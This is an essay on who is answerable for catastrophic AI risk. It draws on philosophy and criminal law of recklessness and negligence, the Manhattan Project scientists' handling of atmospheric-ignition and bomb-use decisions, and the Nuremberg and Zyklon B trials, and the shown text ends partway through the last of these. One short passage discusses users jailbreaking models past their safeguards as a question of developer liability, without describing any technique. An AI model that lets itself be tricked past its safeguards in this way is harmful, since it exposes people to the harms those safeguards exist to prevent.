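# Who is answerable for catastrophic risk from AI: developers, their leaders, and the comparisons with nuclear weapons and the Nuremberg trials

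## What it means to be answerable for a risk

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders have warned that the technology could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or the collapse of essential systems, with human extinction as the extreme case. The companies continue to build it, and no regulator has powers over them like those that nuclear regulators hold. Whether anyone is answerable for this danger is a moral question as well as a legal one. People who argue about it often cite the making of the atomic bomb and the trials of German leaders at Nuremberg after the Second World War.

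The atomic bomb killed people in two cities, and the defendants at Nuremberg answered for millions of dead. No AI catastrophe has happened, which makes both comparisons harder to apply. A developer can reply that nobody is guilty of a disaster that has not occurred. That is true if "guilty" means guilty of the deaths, but it leaves open whether the developer is responsible in one of that word's other senses.

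### Causing, preventing, deserving blame, paying

A person can cause a harm without deserving blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect, where blaming them seems wrong. A person is morally responsible for an act, an omission or its results when blame or credit for it would be justified.

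A duty to prevent harm instead concerns what could still happen. A lifeguard has this duty before anyone is in trouble, and can neglect it on a day when nobody drowns.

Legal liability does not always imply blame. In civil law it usually means paying compensation, and under strict liability a company must pay for harm it caused however careful it was. Criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, as Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on generative AI, explains. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drew up for US state legislatures, merely failing to act is a crime only if the definition of the offence covers it or the law imposes a duty to act.

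In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) distinguishes responsibility from accountability, which means having to answer for an outcome or face sanctions for it. People can be responsible for something without ever having to account for it. The complaint against AI developers is roughly that they may have a duty to prevent a catastrophe, and may already be failing in it, but nobody can make them explain themselves.

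### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame. The person must have had enough control over what they did, and must have been aware, in the right way, of what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses the example of John, who presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems he is not to blame.

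Philosophers disagree about how much John must have foreseen to be answerable for the injury. Some, including Michael Zimmerman, hold that he must have believed that exactly this kind of event, including a broken arm, might follow. Others, such as John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini, think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. The dispute matters for AI because developers who warn of catastrophe rarely claim to know which catastrophe it would be.

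A person can be answerable for a harm without having been certain they would cause it. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man named Dorfman who buys arsenic from a chemist known for passing off sugar as arsenic. The powder turns out to be real, and Dorfman kills his wife with it. He is still a murderer, even though he had no good grounds for believing the powder was arsenic and so did not strictly know it.

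Ignorance does not always excuse people, either. Suppose John threw away the instruction booklet he got when he started work at the gym. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", one by which a person causes their own later ignorance. Most philosophers think that such culpable ignorance does not excuse, at least not completely. A developer that skipped a safety test to avoid learning the result would be in John's position. Zimmerman and others argue, however, that John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he was aware at the time that this was wrong. If his ignorance cannot be traced back to an act he was clearly aware was wrong, he is not to blame. On this view, much everyday blame is a mistake. Developers who have published their own warnings would struggle to use this argument, at least about the danger itself.

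### From intent to negligence

The law grades awareness. The *Model Penal Code* has four levels, and a driver who hits a pedestrian can illustrate all of them.

If she steers at him because she wants to kill him, she acts purposely. If she is late for a flight and drives straight through a crowd crossing the road, she acts knowingly, because she is aware that hitting someone is "practically certain", even though she would rather hit no one. If she has six drinks, thinks about the chance of hitting somebody, and drives home anyway, she acts recklessly, because she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. If she is sober but her brakes have felt soft for weeks, and it never crosses her mind that they might fail, she is negligent if that failure to notice the risk is itself a gross departure from reasonable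 care.

Some drivers are too drunk to think about risk at all. Under New York's statute, *Culpability; definitions of culpable mental states* (New York State Senate, 2014), a person who creates the risk and is unaware of it solely because they chose to get drunk still counts as reckless.

The serious accusation against AI developers is recklessness, since few people accuse them of wanting a catastrophe, and a leader who puts the chance at one in ten is far from practically certain of one. Prosecutors often have to infer a defendant's awareness of a danger from memos and emails, but AI leaders have stated theirs publicly. Most of the argument is therefore about the rest of the definition, especially whether the risk is "unjustifiable". A leader who sincerely thought the danger was negligible would not be reckless, though they might be negligent. Some scholars reduce negligence to a formula,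 which others dispute. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives it as P × L > B, meaning that the probability of the harm times the size of the loss exceeds the benefit expected from taking the risk.

American cases suggest that it is not easy to convict a manufacturer on awareness of a risk alone. Just Security describes Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives knew of the design flaw and left it in place to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, who investigators found had been distracted by a streaming device.

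Unlike Ford, Marjorie Knoller was convicted. A jury found her guilty of second-degree murder after her two dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their San Francisco apartment building. There had been about thirty earlier incidents, and she had repeatedly been advised to muzzle the dogs. On appeal, the California Supreme Court held that the implied malice needed for second-degree murder requires awareness of endangering another person's life. Knoller's warnings concerned two particular animals, and she could have acted on them with a muzzle. A public statement that AI might kill everyone describes a far larger harm, but much less specifically. The Ford verdict shows that even a specific warning may not be enough for a conviction.

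### Endangering people who come to no harm

A drunk driver may get home without hurting anyone, but New York can still punish this general kind of conduct if it is bad enough. Under the New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*, it is a felony to recklessly create "a grave risk of death to another person" in circumstances showing depraved indifference to human life, even if nobody is hurt. But as Sarch (2022) points out in *Don't Be Cruel*, many jurisdictions have no general crime of reckless endangerment, and there a lucky driver may face little more than a traffic charge.

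Someone who puts another person's life at risk may wrong them even if no harm follows and no law forbids it. If a man held a revolver with one bullet in it to a sleeping neighbour's head, pulled the trigger, heard a click and went home, most people would think the neighbour had been a victim of something. Fright or distress could not explain this, because the neighbour never found out. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek builds on this kind of thought. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, his view implies that if imposing a risk is wrong, it should not matter that no injury followed. One common account of the wrong appeals to autonomy, because the man made a decision about the neighbour's life that was not his to make.

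Imposing a risk on others cannot always be wrong, since even sober motorists put strangers at some risk. Whether it is wrong must depend on how large the risk is, what it is for and whether those exposed have any say. But if building a system exposes people to a serious and unjustified chance of death, they have a complaint now, which is enough to answer the developer's first reply.

A death would add the problem of moral luck. Two people leave the same party equally drunk and drive home equally badly, and a pedestrian steps out in front of one of them. Most people blame the driver who killed far more than the one who did not. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) also sets out the Control Principle, which most people accept when they hear it: we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess depends on factors under their control. Neither driver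 controlled where the pedestrian was, so under this principle the death does not make one driver more blameworthy than the other.

One way out, which Zimmerman takes, is to say that the unlucky driver is to blame for more things, including a death, but is no more to blame than the lucky one. In *The Criminal Law and the Luck of the Draw* (1994), Sanford Kadish criticizes the legal rule that reduces or cancels punishment when the harm happens not to occur. He finds the rule impossible to defend rationally, though it is accepted almost everywhere in Western law. Sarch tries to make the opposite case, for keeping some luck in the law.

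Suppose that training ever more capable models is a reckless gamble. If Kadish and the Control Principle are right, the developers already deserve about as much blame as they would if it ended in catastrophe. If results do affect blame, they are so far like the driver who got home safely. But a legal system that waits for the result could not try anyone for human extinction, because nobody would be left to hold the trial.

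### Excuse and justification

All of this assumes that the gamble was unjustified, which developers deny. A justification shows that an act was not wrong, while an excuse admits that it was wrong but denies that the person is to blame. If John starts the treadmill to move Mary out of the path of a bullet, he has done the right thing even though it breaks her arm. He would instead have an excuse if he had mistaken the button for a light switch.

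Defences of AI development shift between justification and excuse. The claim that the world is safer with a careful company at the front is a justification, and it depends on that being true. "We had no choice, our rivals would have built it" is nearer to an excuse. Thompson, who has written about officials' excuses for decades, recommends against taking "I had no choice" literally. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) compares officials who say this with Aristotle's sea captain, who must either throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses between those alternatives, although he did not choose to face them. Thompson argues that regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but could still have insisted on safety spending to match the danger. A company that really could not leave the AI race would likewise still decide how much to spend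 on safety and when to release a model.

A harder case is the leader who sincerely but mistakenly believes in the justification. Zimmerman and Rosen hold that blame requires a belief that one is acting wrongly, so such a leader has an excuse unless they are to blame for the mistake itself. Elizabeth Harman and others reply that a person can be blamed if they are aware of the features that make the act wrong, such as that it may kill people, even if they sincerely believe it is right. The debate is unsettled, and it probably divides critics and defenders of AI leaders more than any disagreement about what the leaders knew.

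### Many hands

The examples so far have had one driver, but thousands of people contribute to a frontier model, which makes it difficult to blame any of them for the result. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, calls this difficulty the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to ascribe it to anyone. He rejects both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organization as a whole. On his account, individuals are responsible insofar as their acts or omissions were a cause of the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

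A strict test of cause would excuse everyone, because each participant can claim that someone else would have done the same. This is the replaceability argument. Thompson answers that if the excuse works for one person, it works for all the others, and then nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of other acts sufficient to bring about the result. Describing the outcome narrowly also helps. Perhaps no one person caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but particular people skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well.

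An executive can likewise be answerable without having foreseen that a particular crew would neglect a particular procedure. It is enough that they should have known such mistakes were probable. Thompson's example is a strong incentive to finish a job as fast as possible, which raises the risk that people will compromise safety. Companies competing to release the next AI model have the same kind of incentive.

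A developer can also be answerable for harm that involves a user "jailbreaking" a model, or tricking it past its safeguards. The developer might argue that the user broke the chain of causation between the company and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only when the jailbreak was sophisticated, because otherwise a company could benefit from weak safeguards.

Thompson concedes that even after everyone has received their share of blame, the shares together may not account for the whole disaster. He proposes asking who had the knowledge and power to change a badly designed organization but did not, and naming in advance the people who must watch its structure. They have to be independent and also know the organization well, which usually means having friends inside it. He admits that these two requirements are in tension.

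### Machines that surprise their makers

When a machine can learn, there is further doubt about whether any person controlled the harmful act. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we hold an operator responsible for a machine because the manual lets the operator predict what it will do, and a manufacturer responsible when the machine departs from its specification. Neither rule fits a machine that keeps learning while in use. One of his examples is an adaptive elevator that strands an executive for half an hour and makes him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own parameters in response to traffic in the building. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such actions to answer for them.

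In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, raise the same worry about AI agents, programs that act on their own over long periods. An owner may claim not to have controlled or foreseen an agent's decision, and so keep the profits while others bear the risk. The hardest cases they consider are agents with no traceable owner. But they add that the underlying models are expensive to train and come from a few identifiable companies, which are therefore easier to hold to account.

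The responsibility gap is narrower for catastrophic risk than Matthias's elevator example suggests. His argument concerns a machine's specific behaviour, and he allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling elevators of this type if the manual did not properly warn of their dangers. A company that trains a system it cannot fully predict still fully controls the decision to train it. If foreseeing harm in general terms is enough for blame, as Fischer and Tognazzini hold, then a developer who expected that the system might do something terrible cannot escape blame by pointing out that nobody foresaw the specific harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* adds that it is dangerous to presume that developers can accurately predict the benefits of their systems while their lawyers plead that harm is impossible to predict.

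Developers' own safety documents may narrow the gap further. *Operational Agency* (2026) compares safety logs and risk assessments to the radio receivers that tugboat operators had a duty to use for weather warnings, regardless of industry custom. A prudent developer that has a way to learn of a danger must act on it, and the documents are later evidence of what the company knew.

Criminal liability is harder to establish because most offences require that the defendant acted knowingly or wilfully. Just Security's guide concludes that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields its developers from such charges. Matthias thought society had to either accept the responsibility gap or give up learning machines, and he dismissed giving them up as unrealistic. That may be true for society as a whole, but a company can still decide not to train its next model.

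## The scientists who built the atomic bomb, 1942 to 1946

During the Second World War, a small group of scientists knew of a danger that almost nobody else had heard of. They worked on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs with British help. Many had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. They had to consider the possibility that the first explosion might set fire to the Earth's atmosphere, and that governments would use the bombs on cities. They investigated the atmospheric risk and settled the question among themselves. Some also tried to influence how the bombs would be used, but they mostly failed.

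### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, before the Los Alamos laboratory existed, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered about eight physicists in Berkeley to work out whether an atomic bomb was possible. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what such a bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the explosion made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might collide, fuse and release energy. That energy could heat the neighbouring air until it fused as well, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described the episode in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

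Oppenheimer took the train to see Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton later recalled that they decided they would need experiments to rule the reaction out (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Bethe meanwhile did the calculations and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". The physicist Robert Serber, who was also in Berkeley that summer, remembered it as "a question only for a few hours". But Serber (1992, *The Los Alamos Primer*) adds that Compton talked about it and that it got into a document that went to Washington, where every so often someone noticed it and sent the question back down.

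The best-known calculation is Los Alamos report LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, more than a year after the first bomb test. Bethe said that Konopinski's work had settled the matter before the test. LA-602 compares how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed a reaction rate based on the full size of the nuclei and an energy release of 17.7 million electronvolts per reaction, the most they thought likely. Burning air loses energy through radiation. Its electrons give off X-rays, and because air is transparent to X-rays, their energy escapes instead of heating the next layer.

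The losses were larger than the gains at every temperature. The paper called the ratio between them the safety factor, and expressed unease that it shrank as the air got hotter. It put the dangerous temperature at about 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) estimated in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a bomb would heat the surrounding air to roughly one million degrees. Even at the centre of an ordinary star, which is about twenty times hotter, carbon would take millions of years to burn up.

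LA-602 could not rule out a "distant" chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way. It recommended further work because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. It also said that bombs much larger than those then planned might reach the dangerous temperatures. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, measured the reaction and found that nitrogen fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed, as Wiescher and Langanke explain.

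The project exploded its first bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (2026) gives the yield as equivalent to about 21 kilotons of TNT. Beforehand, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe said that igniting the atmosphere never crossed his mind that morning, and that he was worried about the initiator, a part he had helped design. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

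The physicists were right, and they had good theoretical reasons for their confidence. Most of them believed there was no risk, so it would be hard to call them reckless. But they went ahead without the experiments that Compton remembered agreeing were needed, and everyone who checked the calculations worked for the project. In March 1946 the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman, worried about a planned underwater test, wrote to Bethe that any argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" would look very weak to an outsider.

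### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. By Buck's account, Compton had decided to call off the test if the chance of destroying the world was more than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Compton reportedly said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

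It is very doubtful that Compton's number was ever a real limit. The physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and nothing from which anyone could derive one. Kent contacted Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, and Bethe thought that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe had sounded less certain soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. By the 1970s he was calling it impossible.

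The interview may not be reliable. Philip Ball notes in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* that many of Compton's quotations in the interview repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent still thinks Compton probably gave Buck the figure, because Compton never corrected it even though it made him look as if he had gambled with the future of humanity.

If so, Compton thought a risk of about that size was barely acceptable for the sake of the Allied war effort. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, and nobody had asked them whether they accepted it. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all of them amounts to about 7,000 deaths on average, without counting anyone not yet born. Kent complains that decades later physicists were still deciding such questions by their own personal standards. He wants limits on risk to be agreed well before any experiment,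 and experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

### Joining and leaving

Nobody doubted that an atomic bomb dropped on a city would kill people. The Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard had worried about this since before the war. Early in 1939, soon after German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, he urged physicists in America and France not to publish measurements of the neutrons it releases, which could split more nuclei and start a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results.

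Szilard then changed course and wrote most of the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one, according to *The Atomic Bomb*, a teaching guide to Szilard's later petition. A few friends probably could not have kept the secret for long anyway. Serber recalls that Maurice Goldhaber, whom the authorities kept out of secret work, worked out the theory of the nuclear reactor on his own. Goldhaber was extremely frustrated when he tried to interest colleagues in it, because they had to pretend not to understand.

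Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos from Britain, also joined because of Germany. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) writes that he persuaded himself that the only way to stop Hitler from using a bomb was to be able to retaliate with one. He never thought the Allies should use it, even against the Germans. At Los Alamos he came to doubt that Germany could build a bomb in time, but he stayed in case its scientists found a shortcut. He also recalled that at a dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

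Towards the end of 1944 Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project long before. He decided that his presence was "no longer justified" (quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*) and went back to England before Christmas. Security officers had put together a thick dossier that made him out to be a spy, and they forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb. In 1995 Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash, an organization of scientists who work against nuclear weapons.

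Rotblat left the project because his one reason for doing work he would otherwise have thought wrong no longer applied. Someone who accepts the replaceability argument could conclude that he might as well have stayed, since his departure made no visible difference to the bomb, but he was not claiming that he could stop the project.

Rotblat's colleagues had lost the same reason for working on the bomb, and he later described why they stayed. The most common explanation he heard was curiosity about whether the calculations were correct. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how their work was used. He was not able to explain why he was leaving, so his example could not influence them.

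### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945, a few weeks after Germany surrendered, an advisory group called the Interim Committee, chaired by Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton told the Chicago scientists about its findings the next day. Seven of them then formed a committee under James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate in physics. The others were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Szilard. They finished their report on 11 June.

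*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that scientists in the past "could disclaim direct responsibility" for what people did with their discoveries, but no longer could because the dangers were so much greater. The committee claimed no authority on national policy. Its members felt obliged to speak because they were among the few citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind.

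The committee's case against a surprise attack was mainly strategic. It argued that the basic science was common knowledge, so other countries would have bombs within a few years, and American cities would then be exposed to sudden destruction. Only an international agreement could prevent that, and countries would be reluctant to trust a proposal to abolish atomic weapons from a nation that had secretly built one and suddenly used it. The committee suggested demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If the United Nations and American opinion approved, the United States might then use it on Japan, perhaps after an ultimatum.

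The committee also thought that if no agreement was possible, even a demonstration might be unwise, because the arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" and America would lose time in which to extend its lead. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Stimson had asked a Scientific Panel, made up of Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Oppenheimer, whether a demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender. The panel replied on 16 June with its *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945). It advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. But it could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war, and so saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The members added that scientists had "no claim to special competence"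 in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

This disclaimer was odd because the panel had just answered a mainly political question, whether Japan's leaders would surrender after watching an explosion in a desert. On 21 June the Interim Committee agreed with the panel about a demonstration. It wanted to use the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by other buildings, and it suggested that President Truman tell the Soviet Union that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon.

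Early in 1946, Rabinowitch asked for permission to publish the Franck Report, and the army removed several passages before it was published. One sentence was blacked out so thoroughly that historians could not read it for decades. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found another copy and deciphered the sentence, though one word remains uncertain. In it, the scientists feared that using the bomb early and unannounced "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany".

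### The Szilard petition

Szilard next tried to reach Truman directly with a petition. According to Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, his first draft, dated 3 July 1945, called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked the president not to use them in the present phase of the war. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was milder. Dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test, it asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed it, including the physicist Eugene Wigner and an assistant director, as well as junior chemists, research assistants and a technician.

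Teller refused to sign. He wrote to Szilard that the only hope was to get the facts before the people, and that for this purpose "actual combat-use might even be the best thing". He also wrote that the accident of having worked out this dreadful weapon should not give scientists a voice in how to use it, and that this responsibility had to pass in the end to the people as a whole.

Truman apparently never saw the petition. The FBI was already following Szilard, and on 4 July Groves had asked Winston Churchill's science adviser how to deal with him and his colleagues. Two later government lists sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, thinks officials probably used the lists to retaliate against the signers. The petition stayed secret until 1961.

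American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August, killing at least 150,000 people. Emperor Hirohito announced Japan's surrender on 15 August and cited the new bomb as a reason. The Soviet Union had also entered the war against Japan on 9 August, and historians still argue about how much each event contributed to the surrender.

### Oppenheimer's regrets

Shortly after the first use of the bomb, Oppenheimer wrote to Stimson about his growing concern over its military and political consequences. That October he told Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman later said he had replied that the blood was on his own hands and that Oppenheimer should let him worry about it.

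By 1949 Oppenheimer opposed building the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses fusion. The government held this against him at the 1954 hearing that ended with the loss of his security clearance. Asked when his moral convictions on the subject had developed, he answered, "When it became clear to me that we would use any weapon we had" (quoted in Nautilus). He also told the hearing how scientists behave, saying that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that they argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He said it had been that way with the atomic bomb.

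Oppenheimer's remorse had limits. Near the end of his life he wrote to the physicist David Bohm that he had never expressed regret for his work at Los Alamos. He more openly regretted what governments had failed to do afterwards. When a reporter asked him in 1965 about talks with the Soviet Union to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, he said they were twenty years too late and should have happened "the day after Trinity".

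### Who was answerable

Truman was formally answerable for the bomb. Groves reported to Stimson, Stimson reported to Truman, and voters could punish Truman at the next election. But the voters knew nothing about the weapon until it had destroyed a city, and most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for either. The project had cost more than two billion dollars, and Groves and others believed that only using the bomb would justify the expense to Congress, according to Richard Rhodes's introduction to *The Los Alamos Primer*. Having to account for the money later therefore gave them a reason to drop the bomb. Franck and his colleagues had already answered this argument, writing that Americans had accepted that their country made poison gas without using it and could accept the same for atomic bombs.

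Teller's letter and the Scientific Panel's disclaimer both support the view that scientists owe their government only technical advice. This view has considerable merit. Nobody had elected the scientists, and most of them knew little about the fighting or about Japan's diplomacy. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, later wrote that the administration could not treat Japanese peace inquiries through Moscow as proof that Japan would surrender. American bombers had also been burning Japanese cities for months and had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians, so many officials did not see an atomic attack as a new kind of act.

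But the argument that the public should decide is much weaker when the public cannot know there is a decision to make. Teller saw this difficulty, so he wanted to get the facts out, but he proposed to do that by using the bomb in combat, before the public had any chance to decide.

Szilard drew the opposite conclusion in his letter of 4 July 1945, which accompanied the petition to colleagues at other sites. He argued that the scientists' responsibility was greater because the American people were unaware of the choice, so only the scientists could form an opinion and declare it. He thought the petition was unlikely to change Truman's mind, but he wanted many scientists to go on record as opposing the bomb's use on moral grounds.

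Szilard also compared his colleagues with the Germans. He wrote that many of them were inclined to say that individual Germans shared the guilt for their country's acts because they had not protested. He thought the defence that protest would have been useless hardly seemed acceptable, even though the Germans would have risked their lives and liberty by speaking out. The scientists, he wrote, risked only the displeasure of some of the people in charge. Four months later, the trial of Germany's surviving leaders opened in Nuremberg.

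## The trials of leaders and industrialists, 1945 to 1951

Critics who want to put AI leaders on trial usually point to Nuremberg. The main trial there established that people who act for a state can be held personally responsible for its crimes, but it settled little about business. British and American judges tried industrialists in smaller trials between 1946 and 1948. The defendants included men accused of selling poison gas to the SS, the Nazi organization that ran the concentration camps, or of using its prisoners as slave labour. Many said they had not known what was happening, or that the government had left them no choice.

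### What the main tribunal decided

Until 1945 international law dealt almost entirely with states. On 8 August 1945 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in London that created the International Military Tribunal, with an attached Charter defining the crimes it would try. The historian Guillaume Mouralis told Justice Info, a news site about war crimes trials, that there were four charges. Crimes against peace meant planning or waging a war of aggression. War crimes were violations of the laws and customs of war. Crimes against humanity included murdering, enslaving and persecuting civilians, even where a country's own law allowed it. The fourth charge, conspiracy, covered joining a common plan to commit the other crimes.

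The jurist Antonio Cassese records in *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law* that on 1 October 1946 the Nuremberg judges sentenced twelve defendants to death and seven to prison terms of between ten years and life, and acquitted three. The judges reasoned that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities", so the law could be enforced only by punishing individuals.

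This ruled out two defences. A minister or head of state could not claim that the act was the state's and not his own. A subordinate could not escape responsibility by showing that he had followed orders, though the Charter allowed the judges to reduce his punishment for that reason. The tribunal added that the test was whether the subordinate had in fact been able to make a moral choice. This left a limited defence for people who had acted under real compulsion, and the industrialists later tried to use it.

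### Punishing people under a new law

The defence lawyers objected that aggressive war was not a crime when their clients planned it. Under the principle of no crime without law, nobody may be punished for an act that was not a crime when it was committed. Germany had signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of national policy, but the pact contained no penalties and no provision for trying individuals. The objection was weaker against the charge of war crimes, because armies had punished soldiers for those long before 1939.

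The tribunal replied that the principle was a rule of justice and did not limit what sovereign states could do. It reasoned that a leader who attacked a neighbouring country in breach of treaties must have known he was doing wrong, so it would have been unjust to let him go unpunished. The judges also pointed out that the 1907 Hague Convention on the conduct of war set no penalties either, yet courts had punished people for breaking it.

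American judges who later tried Nazi lawyers and judges at Nuremberg made a broader argument. International law has no parliament and grows out of treaties, customs and court decisions, so the judges thought that applying the rule against retroactive law to such decisions "would have been to strangle that law at birth". The Mazal Library, an online archive of the trial records, reproduces the passage.

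The main tribunal's reply is a good moral argument, but it does not show that anyone had made aggressive war a crime for individuals. It depends on the defendants having known that they were breaking their country's promises, so it would be much weaker against most AI developers today, who act openly, have their government's permission, and break no treaty.

The other common complaint was that the trial was victors' justice. Twist, in a thesis on the retroactive law objection, describes the Charter as "unilaterally enacted by the Allies". All the judges came from the four powers that had written it. The Soviet Union, which had invaded Poland in September 1939 shortly after Germany, supplied one of the judges who ruled on aggressive war. The Allies signed the Charter two days after bombing Hiroshima and one day before bombing Nagasaki, and no Allied leader had to defend either attack in court.

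The tribunal took some account of the Allies' own conduct. Admiral Karl Dönitz was charged with unrestricted submarine warfare, but the American admiral Chester Nimitz said in written evidence that the United States had done the same in the Pacific. The judges did not base Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of submarine law. The Allies' conduct did not make the defendants innocent, but it shows that the new accountability applied only to the losing side.

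In December 1946 the General Assembly of the United Nations affirmed the principles behind the Charter and the judgment. It then asked the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, to write them down. The *Formulation of the Nürnberg Principles* says the Commission did not need to ask whether they were principles of international law, because the General Assembly had already affirmed them. The Commission finished the seven Nuremberg Principles in 1950. Under the fourth, orders do not relieve a person of responsibility "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The seventh makes complicity in any of the crimes a crime as well.

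The General Assembly sent the text to governments for comment and never formally adopted or rejected it. Cassese thinks some of the principles were new in 1946 and that it is debatable whether they had become binding custom by 1950, though most lawyers regard them as binding now. The Commission commented that only high-ranking officers and high state officials could wage a war of aggression, which made it hard to convict a company director of that crime.

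### The Zyklon B suppliers

In March 1946, while the main trial was still under way, a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a pest-control firm called Tesch and Stabenow. Bruno Tesch owned the firm, Karl Weinbacher was his deputy and Joachim Drosihn was the senior gassing technician. The firm dealt in Zyklon B, a prussic acid product that killed lice and other vermin. Tesch said in a sworn statement, published by The National Archives in Britain, that his firm had the sole right to supply it east of the Elbe. Another company made the gas and sent it directly to customers, including SS concentration camps.

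The prosecution accused the three men of supplying gas for killing Allied nationals in the camps, "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used". According to the official report, *The Zyklon B Case*, the court had to be sure that Allied nationals had died from Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused had known its purpose. Tesch's lawyer argued that selling a product with legitimate uses was no war crime, and that even knowing the gas's purpose would not be enough to convict him.

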